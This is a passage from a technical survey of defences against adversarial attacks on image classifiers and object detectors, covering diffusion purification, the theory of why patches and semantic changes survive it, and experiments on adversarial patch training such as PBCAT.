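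At t* = 0.15, the noise is about eight times as large as what remains of the 8/255 change. But what remains of the full-contrast change is almost four times as large as the noise, so a black-and-white patch would still be plainly visible. The noise exceeds the 8/255 change at about t* = 0.015 but does not exceed the full-contrast change until about t* = 0.40. By then, it also exceeds the difference between any black and white pixel in the photograph itself.

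A paler patch that moves values by 0.3 on this scale keeps only 0.27 at t* = 0.15, which is less than the noise.

A pattern can still be detected when it is weaker than the noise at each pixel. The eye can pick out a large pale letter on a grainy photograph because it combines many pixels, and a network can do the same. When someone who knows the pattern adds up n pixel values with the right signs, the signal grows with n but the noise grows only with √n. For the faint change at t* = 0.15, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.12 for one value, 1.2 for 100 values and about 47 for all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image. In principle, the perturbation is therefore still easy to detect after the forward process. If it disappears, that is because the denoiser does not treat it as part of a plausible image.

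The CIFAR10 measurements by Liu and Wei fit this. After 20 of 1,000 noising steps (t* = 0.02), the noise at each pixel is larger than an 8/255 change. But when the attacker knew the random draws, robust accuracy was 1.0% with 20 steps of purification and 35.3% with 150.

Useful content survives for the same reason. At t* = 0.5, each pixel value of a face is mostly noise, yet for 87.6% of unattacked faces, a classifier given DiffPure's output still judged correctly whether the person was smiling. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, describes the linear schedule as excessively noisy for images of 64 by 64 pixels or smaller. An object in such an image covers few pixels, so there are fewer pixel values to combine, and the same t* can do more damage than in a large photograph.

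### Choosing the noise level

DiffPure must add enough noise to remove the perturbation but not so much that it erases the image's subject. When Nie and colleagues raised the noise level, t*, on CIFAR10, accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best t* was between 0.075 and 0.1 for norm-bounded attacks and 0.15 for StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

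The face tests show the same trade-off at higher noise levels. Raising t* from 0.4 to 0.5 increased the smiling classifier's robust accuracy from 55.7% to 59.1% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered faces from 89.8% to 87.6%.

*DiffAttack* (2023), a paper on attacking diffusion purification, also finds that robust accuracy peaks at a moderate noise level. It adds that low levels do badly partly because the reverse process is short, which makes it easier for the attacker to compute gradients through the whole defence.

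No single t* suits every attack, and the defender seldom knows which attack to expect. A value that works against faint noise may leave a patch almost intact, while one high enough to remove the patch may also change the subject of unpatched photographs. DiffPure may be unable to remove some changes at any practical value of t*. Nie and colleagues state that it cannot defend against colour-related corruptions, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

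### Varying the noise by region or frequency

DiffPure applies the same noise level to the whole image. Several later methods are designed to ease the trade-off by adding more noise where the perturbation is expected to do harm.

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, vary the noise by region. They run the image through the classifier once and record where its internal activations are strongest. The regions above a threshold form a mask. Pixels inside the mask receive strong noise (level t_l) and the rest receive weak noise (level t_s). Denoising then has two stages:

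1. Between t_l and t_s, the diffusion model rebuilds only the masked regions. The surroundings come from the input, with noise added to match the current level, as in the repair of a damaged photograph.
2. Below t_s, the noise level is the same everywhere and the model denoises the whole picture.

At first the rebuilt regions matched the texture around them but showed the wrong content. Adding noise again and repeating the denoising 20 times at each step fixed this but used a lot of time and memory. Pei and colleagues replaced the repetitions with a single jump to a noisier level and back, which cut both by 90%.

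The evaluation uses norm-bounded attacks, so the method's value against patches is uncertain. A patch that dominates the classifier's activations would fall inside the mask and receive strong noise, which should help. But the object the classifier is meant to recognise may well fall there too, and an attacker who knows the method might design a patch that keeps activations low in its own region.

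*MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) varies the noise by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and areas of colour, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations from common norm-bounded attacks are concentrated in the high frequencies, where natural images have little energy.

MANI-Pure divides the spectrum of the input into bands and computes the average magnitude M_i of each. It gives band i the weight 1/(M_i^γ + ε₀), so weaker bands get larger weights. Here γ controls how sharply the weights differ, and ε₀ prevents division by zero. MANI-Pure then converts the weights into a map of noise strength across the picture. During denoising it also uses an earlier technique, FreqPure, which copies the low-frequency magnitudes from the input into the result. FreqPure also keeps the low-frequency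 phases (the positions of the waves) close to those of the input.

This preserves unaltered images well. Huang and colleagues tested it with CLIP, a model that matches images to text:

| Accuracy on unaltered images | No defence | DiffPure | MANI-Pure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 94.73% | 86.52% | 94.14% |
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 71.1% | 73.1% |

They also report 68.9% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 4/255, compared with 42.9% for DiffPure. That comparison is weaker evidence because they ran the standard version of AutoAttack, which Nie and colleagues describe as mainly suited to defences without randomness. Nie and colleagues also ran a version made for defences that use randomness.

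All the attacks in this evaluation are norm-bounded too, and the design relies on faint adversarial noise being concentrated in high frequencies, which may not be true of patches. A patch has sharp edges and may have fine texture, but its large shapes and blocks of colour are low-frequency content, which MANI-Pure is designed to keep in the purified image.

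## Why semantic changes can pass through both defences

A semantic change gets past purification if the purifier keeps enough of it for the classifier to mislabel the result. Adversarial training alone has no purifier, so only the classifier's response matters. Theoretical results apply to both stages, and they also limit how many semantic changes any defence should ignore.

### What an ideal purifier keeps

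Suppose a diffusion model had learned the score perfectly. Its reverse process would turn a noisy image x_t into a clean image x₀ drawn at random from the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each clean image in light of the noisy one. By Bayes' rule,

p(x₀ | x_t) ∝ p(x₀) · exp(−‖x_t − √α·x₀‖² / (2(1 − α)))

The factor p(x₀) is the image prior. The exponential measures how well x₀ fits the noisy input. A clean image is a likely output only if both factors are reasonably high.

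Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this rule in *DensePure* for a reverse process that starts from a scaled copy of the attacked image x_a, with no noise added. The density of the output is then proportional to p(x₀)·exp(−‖x₀ − x_a‖² / (2σ²)), where σ² = (1 − α)/α. At t* = 0.15, σ² is about 0.27 and the output has to stay close to the input. At t* = 0.5, σ² is about 11.6, so the prior has far more influence. Neither formula has a term for attackers or labels; the purifier removes whatever is improbable under the prior and keeps the rest.

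A simple case shows how much it keeps. Take one direction in pixel space, meaning one fixed pattern of changes to the pixels, and suppose that natural images vary along it in a bell curve with standard deviation s. If an attacker shifts an image by δ along this direction, the noisy image shifts by √α·δ. The average output is √α·s²/(αs² + 1 − α) times the noisy value, so it shifts by δ times

αs² / (αs² + 1 − α)

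This is the average fraction of the change that survives. The calculation is only an illustration, because real images do not follow a bell curve. With pixel values from −1 to 1 and the noise schedule of the previous section, it gives:

| Standard deviation s of natural images | Kept at t* = 0.1 | Kept at t* = 0.15 | Kept at t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.34% | 0.15% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.09% |
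| 1 | 90% | 79% | 8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 90% |

Changes survive along directions in which natural images vary widely. The size of the change, δ, does not affect the fraction at all.

The value of s can be as high as 10, even though pixels only run from −1 to 1, because a direction can involve thousands of pixels at once. If an attacker brightens a 50-by-50 square by 0.3 in each of its 7,500 values, the L2 size of the change is 0.3 × √7,500 ≈ 26. If the average brightness of such a square also varies by about 0.3 between photographs, then s is 26 too, and purification at t* = 0.15 keeps 99.96% of the change. A noise pattern of 8/255 spread over a whole 224-by-224 image has almost the same L2 size, 24, but if natural images vary by only 0.02 along that pattern, purification reduces it from 24 to just 0.04. Single runs vary around these averages with a standard deviation of at most 0.73,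 far too little to hide the bright square.

By this calculation, even a patch too pale to stand out from the noise at each pixel can survive, because a bright square is not improbable under the model. The same reasoning would explain why DiffPure fails against colour changes, since the overall colour of photographs varies widely. Nie and colleagues describe DiffPure as removing small local structures and preserving global ones. The bell-curve calculation suggests that whether a change survives depends instead on how widely photographs vary in the direction of that change. A patch is local, but its broad shapes and colours may lie along directions in which photographs vary widely.

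Real images depart from the bell curve in a way that helps high-contrast patches. Most fine detail in a photograph is weak, but a few edges are strong. Suppose s is 0.02 in 99% of images and 1 in the other 1%. If an ideal purifier at t* = 0.15 starts from the scaled image without noise, as in Xiao and colleagues' method, it keeps under 1% of a shift of 0.5 but 79% of a shift of 3. This is because the small shift is more likely to be noise, while the large one is more likely to be a real edge. A high-contrast patch may therefore survive even if it looks nothing like a natural object.

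The output can also jump between separate kinds of image, as in the one-pixel example in the previous section. Real models only approximate the score function, although Xiao and colleagues bound how far the output distribution can drift when the approximation is close.

Their own defence runs the reverse process several times with different random draws, labels each result and takes a majority vote. This improved guaranteed accuracy under L2-bounded changes on ImageNet by an average of 7%. Voting protects against an unlucky draw, but it cannot help much if most draws keep the patch and the classifier mislabels them.

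### Errors on images that look natural

If purification works as intended, its output looks like a natural image, but it may still get the wrong label. The purifier may have failed by producing an image that now shows another class. Or the image may still show the right class and the classifier mislabels it, which a better purifier would not fix.

Researchers often describe this second kind of failure using a manifold, a thin curved surface that contains the natural images and very little else. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, argue that adversarial examples on the manifold are generalisation errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on images the classifier has not seen before.

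Their most direct test used FONTS, a dataset they made from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Each picture has 784 pixels, but a handful of numbers determines it completely, so the manifold is known exactly. They attacked classifiers with an ordinary PGD-style attack, which changed the pixels within an L∞ limit of 0.3. A second attack changed only the underlying numbers, such as the angle or the scale, so its results always stayed on the manifold.

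The ordinary attacks left the manifold almost at right angles. When Stutz and colleagues searched for the point on the manifold nearest to the attacked image, they nearly always recovered the original picture, so an ideal purifier would have undone the attack. But their search had an advantage over a real purifier because they fixed the letter and typeface at their true values. If an attack stays on the manifold, a purifier has nothing to correct, since the nearest natural image is the attacked image itself.

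Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, the test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. This is good evidence that the on-manifold failures have the same source as ordinary test errors, at least for FONTS. They saw a similar pattern on handwritten characters and a weaker one on pictures of clothing, where they had to approximate the manifold with a generative model. On faces of 56 by 48 pixels, many of the generated examples were not very realistic, and the study did not include large photographs.

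On-manifold errors can occur on images that people also find ambiguous. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) also uses images from a fully known generating process, and some of the ordinary errors it examines are on such images. Adversarial errors of a standard model were often less ambiguous, but those of a model trained with pixel noise were almost as excusable as ordinary test errors. An attack success rate can therefore include images that a person would also hesitate to classify.

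Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, explain how a very accurate classifier can have errors close to almost every input. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet PGD, confined to the surface of the sphere, found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

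They proved that this closeness follows from the error rate. Let p be the accuracy on the inner sphere and n the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives about 0.10 and an error rate of one in ten million gives about 0.23. Cutting the errors by a factor of 100,000 thus little more than doubles the distance. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a cap that covers just 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and most points lie near its edge.

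Gilmer and colleagues found that the result does not apply neatly to real images. For handwritten digits, they constructed a set that contains 1% of the data and lies an average of 6.59 from a digit. A trained network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The network was much less robust than its error rate required, so it could be made more robust without becoming more accurate. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the geometric argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, leaves open whether real images have enough structure to be exempt from the argument.

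An attacker could look for natural-looking pictures that the classifier already gets wrong. Purification would leave such pictures largely unchanged. Norm-bounded adversarial training targets different changes and often increases ordinary errors. Stutz and colleagues attribute this increase to the network also having to learn noise patterns that lie off the manifold. On FONTS, an adversarially trained network needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training. Without the extra data, it may misclassify more natural-looking pictures than an ordinary network does, giving an attacker more of them to use.

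### Why a defence cannot ignore every semantic change

A classifier that gave every image the same label would be useless, but no perturbation could change its output. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this classifier as the limiting case of robustness. It is excessively invariant, meaning that its answer stays the same even when the correct answer changes.

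A less extreme example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. This makes the classifier highly robust to small L∞ changes, because most of them do not move a pixel across the threshold. But the conversion also erases real differences. Jacobsen and colleagues show two pictures that people read as different digits but that become identical after the conversion.

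Ordinary networks have this problem too. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an ImageNet classifier that can be run in reverse. Its error rate was 29.5%, similar to standard networks of the time. They took the part of the network's internal state that determines the label for one photograph, combined it with the rest of the internal state for a second photograph, and ran the network in reverse to produce an image. The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave them exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. A gradient-based attack produced the same failure in ResNet152, a conventional network. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the standard training loss, which gives a network no incentive to use all the information relevant to the class.

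That 2018 paper also defines "semantic" more narrowly than most work on patches does. A change is semantic if it alters the correct label and a nuisance otherwise. By that definition, even a conspicuous sticker beside a banana is a nuisance that a defence should ignore.

Robustness training can make a model more likely to ignore changes that alter the true class. Tramèr and colleagues define ε* as the size of the smallest change that turns a picture into another class. If the training limit ε is below ε*, changes larger than ε that do not affect the class can still fool the model. If ε is above ε*, the model learns to ignore a change that alters the class. Only a distance measure that matched human judgement would avoid both failures.

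They tested this on edited digits like the altered 3 described earlier, comparing the models' answers with the new human labels. When only a few pixels were altered, an undefended network matched the new labels 80% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at an L∞ limit of 0.3 matched them 56% of the time. When the edits stayed within that L∞ limit, the rates were 33% and 0%. Networks trained at a limit of 0.2 also failed this way more often than undefended ones when the edits reached 0.3 or more, so the excess invariance extended beyond the training limit.

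Training that also shifted and rotated the digits brought the models closer to human judgement, but at large perturbation limits they still did worse than an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues expect similar conflicts in any dataset with small objects, because a small L2 change can cover one up.

The trade-off also applies to a purifier. Under the bell-curve formula, more noise shrinks an attacker's change and a real difference between two classes by the same fraction when both lie along the same direction.

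Robustness to patches is still possible, as people can recognise a banana with a sticker next to it. The argument rules out a defence that ignores every semantic change, but resisting patches only requires ignoring changes that don't affect the correct label. Neither a norm limit nor a diffusion model trained without reference to the classifier separates these changes from those that do affect the label, so that distinction has to come from somewhere else, such as the choice of training examples.

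### Whether a better prior could remove a patch

An object can look natural and still be improbable where it is, like a toaster halfway up a tree. A diffusion model that had learned enough about scenes might give the patched photograph such a low probability that purification would remove the patch.

A second theorem by Xiao and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how improbable the patch would have to be. They simplify the purifier so that it returns the single most probable clean image instead of a random draw. Let x₀ be a clean image that the classifier labels correctly, and x₀′ one to which it gives a different label. The purifier prefers x₀ to x₀′ if

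(x_a − x₀)·(x₀′ − x₀) < σ²·log(p(x₀)/p(x₀′)) + ½‖x₀′ − x₀‖²

The left side grows as the attack moves the picture from x₀ towards x₀′. If x₀ and x₀′ are equally probable, the logarithm is zero and the comparison favours x₀ until the picture is halfway to x₀′.

With a patch, the attacked photograph is itself a candidate for the output, so the attack has gone the whole way and x_a = x₀′. The purifier then prefers the clean image only if

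log(p(x₀)/p(x₀′)) > ‖x₀′ − x₀‖² / (2σ²)

For a 50-by-50 patch, the required log-ratio is:

| Patch | t* = 0.15 | t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 0.3 | about 1,250 | about 29 |
| Every value switched between −1 and 1 | about 56,000 | about 1,290 |

These numbers are easier to reach than they look, because the log-probability of an image is a sum over all 150,528 values. A total of 1,250 averages only 0.008 per value, and a prior that captured context might well reach that total for a pale patch. Adding more noise lowers the requirement a lot, but it also removes more of the scene.

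The experiments so far offer only indirect support. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, used a diffusion model to turn images into noise and back, then trained a simple classifier on the results. The classifier could distinguish attacked images from clean ones on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, and could often identify the type of attack. A diffusion model therefore holds information that can expose some attacks. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples of attacks, which an ordinary purifier does not have, and detecting an attack is easier than restoring the picture. Gilmer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for their spheres, where nothing distinguishes an adversarial error from any other. This may be because real attacked images usually contain unnatural noise, which points on a sphere cannot.

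Stickers, posters, packaging and printed T-shirts are also common in ordinary photographs. A model trained on them has learned that almost any pattern can appear on a flat surface. A model that removed every odd object would damage many harmless pictures. The objection is probably strongest for objects that are plainly out of place, and weaker for a patch designed as a label on a bottle.

### Training on a wider set of changes

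Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to train a network against every change that people would not notice. They measured how different two images look with LPIPS, a distance that compares the internal activations of a neural network:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖

Here φ(x) is the list of activations that image x produces, scaled so that no layer dominates. In a study with online participants, LPIPS matched human judgements well across seven types of perturbation. Perceptual adversarial training works like standard adversarial training, except that each attack must stay within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original image.

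Laidlaw and colleagues tested their perceptually trained network on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against five attacks: L∞ changes, L2 changes, small spatial distortions, recolouring, and changes made through JPEG compression. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. Accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% after training on L2 attacks and 0.5% after training on L∞ attacks, although the perceptual training had used none of the five directly. Training on a well-chosen set of changes can thus protect against alterations that no simple norm covers, including some changes of colour.

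Training against the wider set lowers accuracy under L∞ attacks. In a CIFAR10 comparison compiled by Nie and colleagues, perceptual training gave 30.2% accuracy under these attacks, compared with 49.0% for a network trained on them. Under StAdv, the pixel-shifting attack, perceptual training gave 46.4%, compared with 4.8% for the L∞-trained network. DiffPure did better than both networks, with 70.0% under L∞ attacks and 55.0% under StAdv. Its lower StAdv figure is consistent with purification working less well on changes that resemble natural variation, but the attacks may simply differ in strength.

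Patches fall outside the set because, as Laidlaw and colleagues note, a patch may be perfectly visible, whereas their method covers only changes too small to notice. Raising the limit to include patches would fail much as raising a norm limit does, since a limit high enough to allow a sticker may also allow the object to be replaced. Training on patches directly, as described earlier, avoids this problem because the mask limits the attack to part of the picture.

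### What counts as "on the manifold"

The manifold argument is exact for spheres and for FONTS, where the researchers defined the data themselves. For photographs, Stutz and colleagues say the manifold is usually unknown. They approximated it with a generative model or with the 50 nearest training images, and a different approximation could change whether the same picture counts as on or off the manifold. Lorenz and colleagues use "manifold" differently, to mean the patterns a particular diffusion model has learned.

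Whether a scene with a printed patch lies on the manifold depends on how the manifold is defined. If it contains every picture a camera could take, the scene is on it, because someone can stick the patch to a wall and photograph it. If it contains only pictures that are reasonably common in some collection, the scene is probably off it. If the diffusion model defines the manifold, the answer may change when the developer trains a better model.

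Xiao and colleagues point out that an ideal purifier can output only images whose probability density under the data distribution is above zero. This does not guarantee a return to the manifold. A bell curve is above zero everywhere, and so is any distribution that includes a little camera noise, so for such distributions the condition excludes no images. The relevant quantity is how probable an image is compared with the alternatives, which is what the posterior formula contains. The argument about on-manifold errors does not require a manifold either, only images that the purifier leaves largely unchanged and the classifier mislabels.

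### Predictions for the experiments

The arguments lead to different expectations, and some results would count against them.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal purifier keeps changes that are common in natural images | Natural-looking patches and colour shifts remain visible after purification more often than noise-like changes of equal size and contrast | DiffPure removes both equally well |
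| Natural-looking attacks exploit ordinary classifier errors | With the same purifier, a more accurate classifier resists better, and attacks work without knowledge of the defence | Success is unrelated to accuracy on ordinary images |
| Adversarial training protects mainly within its set of changes | Training on patches helps against similar patches much more than norm-bounded training does | Norm-bounded training works about as well |
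| Ignoring more semantic changes causes excessive invariance | Stronger defences more often miss edits that really change the class | A defence ignores patches and still agrees with people about such edits |
| A better prior can recognise a patch as out of place | Better diffusion models remove out-of-place patches while leaving the scene intact | Better models preserve the patches more faithfully |

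A single attack success rate can seldom separate these explanations. If a patched photograph is still misclassified after DiffPure, the purifier may have kept the patch, or it may have removed it and damaged the object. Inspecting the purified picture would show which happened. If people still see the original class in it, a second, independently trained classifier can show whether the error is specific to one network or more widespread.

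Experiments also need to control for contrast, because a high-contrast patch may survive whether or not it looks natural. The fairest comparison would use patches of the same size, position and contrast that differ only in how natural they look.

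## Controlled tests of adversarial training on patches

Experiments on image classifiers and object detectors indicate that adversarial training can protect a model well against patches if the training includes them. Norm-bounded adversarial training, which uses only faint changes to the image, gives weaker and less reliable protection. The experiments also show that a model may resist the kind of patch it was trained on but fail on patches in another position or style.

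### Rectangles on faces and road signs

In 2019, Wu and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten people and attacked them by digitally adding patterned eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of each photograph. The attacker knew the networks' weights and could choose any colours inside the frames. The most robust network trained against norm-bounded perturbations stayed below 40% accuracy under strong attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered faces was below 70%, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary network. In a second test, which put adversarial stickers on 40 stop signs, the ordinary network was 25% accurate and the best network trained against norm-bounded perturbations was 42.5% accurate.

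Training on faint noise did protect against that kind of noise. One face network trained this way kept 74% accuracy under changes of 8/255, but only 34% against a patch covering a tenth of the picture. Wu and colleagues concluded that the training attacks differed too much from physical attacks.

They therefore trained on adversarial rectangles. They slid a plain grey rectangle across each image, kept the position that raised the loss most, and ran PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle. A faster version used the gradient to shortlist a few positions. With the full search, accuracy on the attacked stop signs rose to 90.5%, while accuracy on unaltered road signs of all types fell from 98.7% to 92.5%. With the shortlist, accuracy was 84% on the attacked stop signs and 95.8% on the unaltered signs.

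They also tested the networks against the patch attack of Brown and colleagues:

| Share of image covered | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary training | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Faces, norm-bounded training | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Faces, rectangle training | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
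| Signs, ordinary training | 98.4% | 75.9% | 58.6% | 40.7% | 33.1% | 22.5% |
| Signs, norm-bounded training | 96.8% | 86.9% | 70.2% | 66.1% | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| Signs, rectangle training | 94.7% | 90.7% | 88.4% | 81.8% | 72.3% | 58.7% |

The training rectangles covered about 10% of a face image and 5% of a sign image, so the protection extended to patches somewhat larger than those used in training. On faces, the protection had mostly disappeared when patches covered 25% of the image. Norm-bounded training helped against every patch size on signs, but on faces it made the smallest patch more damaging.

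Rectangle training also helped against shapes absent from training, including a large triangle and a heart covering 8% of the face. It did not protect against faint noise on faces, where accuracy at 8/255 was 0%, the same as for the ordinary network. The attacker could fill each shape with any pattern, so these results are weak evidence about patches made to look natural.

### Position and attack strength

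*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) describes a training attack that changes both the patch's pixels and its location. After each change to the pixels, the attack tries shifting the patch two pixels up, down, left or right, and keeps the shift that raises the loss most. The patches measured 8 by 8 pixels on 32-by-32 images and stayed outside the central 10-by-10 area so that they did not hide the object.

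The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 and on German road signs. The researchers ran new attacks on each trained network, with up to 1,000 steps and 33 random starts for each image.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR10, unaltered | CIFAR10, attacked | Signs, unaltered | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Random colours | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
| Adversarial, one fixed position | 89.9% | 14.9% | 97.9% | 6.1% |
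| Adversarial, random positions | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Adversarial, optimised positions | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

Covering part of the image with random colours helped little. Training with patches at one fixed position did not protect against patches at other positions. The road-sign network scored 97.0% when the attacker used the same position and 14.4% when the attacker used random ones. Unlike norm-bounded training, patch training barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

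Optimised positions did better partly because testing four shifts at every step uses many more passes through the network. When each training attack was limited to 50 passes, random positions gave 64.3% on CIFAR10 and the four-way search only 43.5%. On road signs, a search that tests one random direction per step did best under the same limit.

Accuracy also depended heavily on attack strength. The CIFAR10 network trained with random patch positions kept 81.9% accuracy under an attack of 100 steps but 42.8% under 1,000 steps, so testing with a short attack can greatly overstate the robustness gained from patch training.

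The training also helped against universal patches, which use one pattern on every image. Accuracy under a universal patch aimed at one CIFAR10 class was 25.2% for the ordinary network and 90.9% for the network trained with optimised patch positions. All the attacks started from random pixel values, and the patches did not have to look natural.

### Overfitting to the training patches

Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, showed that protection can also depend on the style of the patches. They used Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, with universal patches covering about 14% of each image.

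The method stores 1,000 patches. At each training step it selects a stored patch, improves it against the current network, trains on the result and moves the stored copy part of the way towards the improved version. This lets training keep up with the changing network without optimising a universal patch from scratch every time. Each stored patch has its own target class, which helps keep the collection varied.

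They compared stored patches that began as random noise with ones that began as pieces of real photographs. An earlier method, which keeps only one patch, served as a baseline. In every case, they optimised new test patches against the trained network:

| Training | Unaltered | Test patches started from noise | Started from photographs | Restricted to low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 3% | 7% |
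| One patch | 49% | 41% | 9% | 15% |
| 1,000 patches, started from noise | 58% | 56% | 32% | 26% |
| 1,000 patches, started from photographs | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% |

The last two networks would have appeared equally robust if tested only on patches that started from noise. A patch that starts from a photograph may no longer look like one after optimisation, so this experiment tests a change of style more than natural appearance.

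Metzen and colleagues also trained a traffic light detector, using patches that covered 0.45% of the image. A patch reduced the ordinary detector's mean average precision from 0.41 to 0.09, mostly by making it report lights that did not exist. The hardened detector's score fell only to 0.38. Patches optimised against a hardened detector tended to resemble traffic lights, much as attacks on norm-bounded classifiers often produce visible features of another class.

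Training on a few finished patches works less well. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, optimised patches that hide people from the detector YOLOv10, retrained the detector with those patches pasted into its training images, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. Later detectors did better on average, but new patches still lowered their scores. A detector trained only on the newest patches could become weaker against those from the previous round, but including all the earlier patches fixed this. Performance on unaltered images hardly changed. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to optimise, which limited how many the detector could train on.

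### How PBCAT trains a detector

An object detector has to find every object in a picture and draw a box around it. Patch training takes a lot of computation for detectors because each object may need its own patch. In *PBCAT* (patch-based composite adversarial training), Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimate how many passes through the network the earlier methods would need if adapted to detectors. For a picture with five objects, 25 attack steps and four candidate positions per step, their formula gives 5 × 25 × (1 + 4) = 625 passes for one weight update, compared with one for PBCAT.

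The method builds each training image as follows:

1. Give each object a 50% chance of receiving a patch. Place the patch at a random point in the object's box, usually near the centre, with a side equal to 28% of the box's diagonal.
2. Divide the patch into 64 small squares, compute the average size of the loss gradient in each, and keep the 32 squares where it is largest.
3. Change the pixel values in those squares by up to 64/255.
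4. Add faint noise of up to 4/255 to the whole image.

The random position keeps the detector from learning to use the patch as a marker for the box. The gradient shows where small changes affect the loss most, so one pass replaces the search over positions.

Training includes faint noise because some attacks cover a person's clothing and not just a small square, and faint noise can cover the whole picture while leaving every object recognisable. Doubling the side of the training patches instead made the detector less robust to both patch and clothing attacks. Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

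To save time, PBCAT uses "free" adversarial training, an existing technique in which one backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. It trains on each batch eight times, carrying the perturbation from one pass to the next, and cuts the number of training rounds by a factor of eight. It also starts from a network that has already had norm-bounded training. Training the detector Faster R-CNN on eight graphics cards took 44 hours, compared with 34 for norm-bounded training.

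### Results against patches and clothing

Li and colleagues trained on COCO, a set of everyday photographs of 80 kinds of object, and tested mainly on people. AdvPatch is a square patch placed on the person. AdvTexture is a repeating pattern covering the clothes, and AdvCaT is a camouflage pattern, both tested on computer-rendered figures. The researchers re-optimised every attack for each trained detector. Scores are average precision, where a detection counts as correct if its box's overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

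| Detector and training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, norm-bounded | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| FCOS, ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS, norm-bounded | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR, ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
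| DN-DETR, norm-bounded | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

PBCAT had the highest score in every comparison, and it lowered Faster R-CNN's score on unaltered photographs by less than one point, from 96.2% to 95.4%. The training included no adversarial clothing and no patch stronger than 64/255, so the protection extended to larger areas, higher contrast and new patterns, but unevenly, as the scores of 16.8% and 26.0% show. PBCAT also helped protect the detection of objects other than people. With patches on all 80 kinds of object, Faster R-CNN scored 18.4% after ordinary training, 30.7% after norm-bounded training and 37.8% with PBCAT.

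Further tests on Faster R-CNN separate the effects of PBCAT's parts:

| Changes used in training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Whole patches and faint noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Random half of the small squares and faint noise | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| Half chosen by gradient and faint noise | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

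The paper also reports 63.3% for AdvTexture with the full method. Training on patches alone gave no protection even against AdvPatch, which is surprising given how well patch training works on classifiers. The reason is unclear, but patches capped at 64/255 and improved one step at a time may have been too weak. The best results required combining patches with norm-bounded noise.

### Norm-bounded training on detectors

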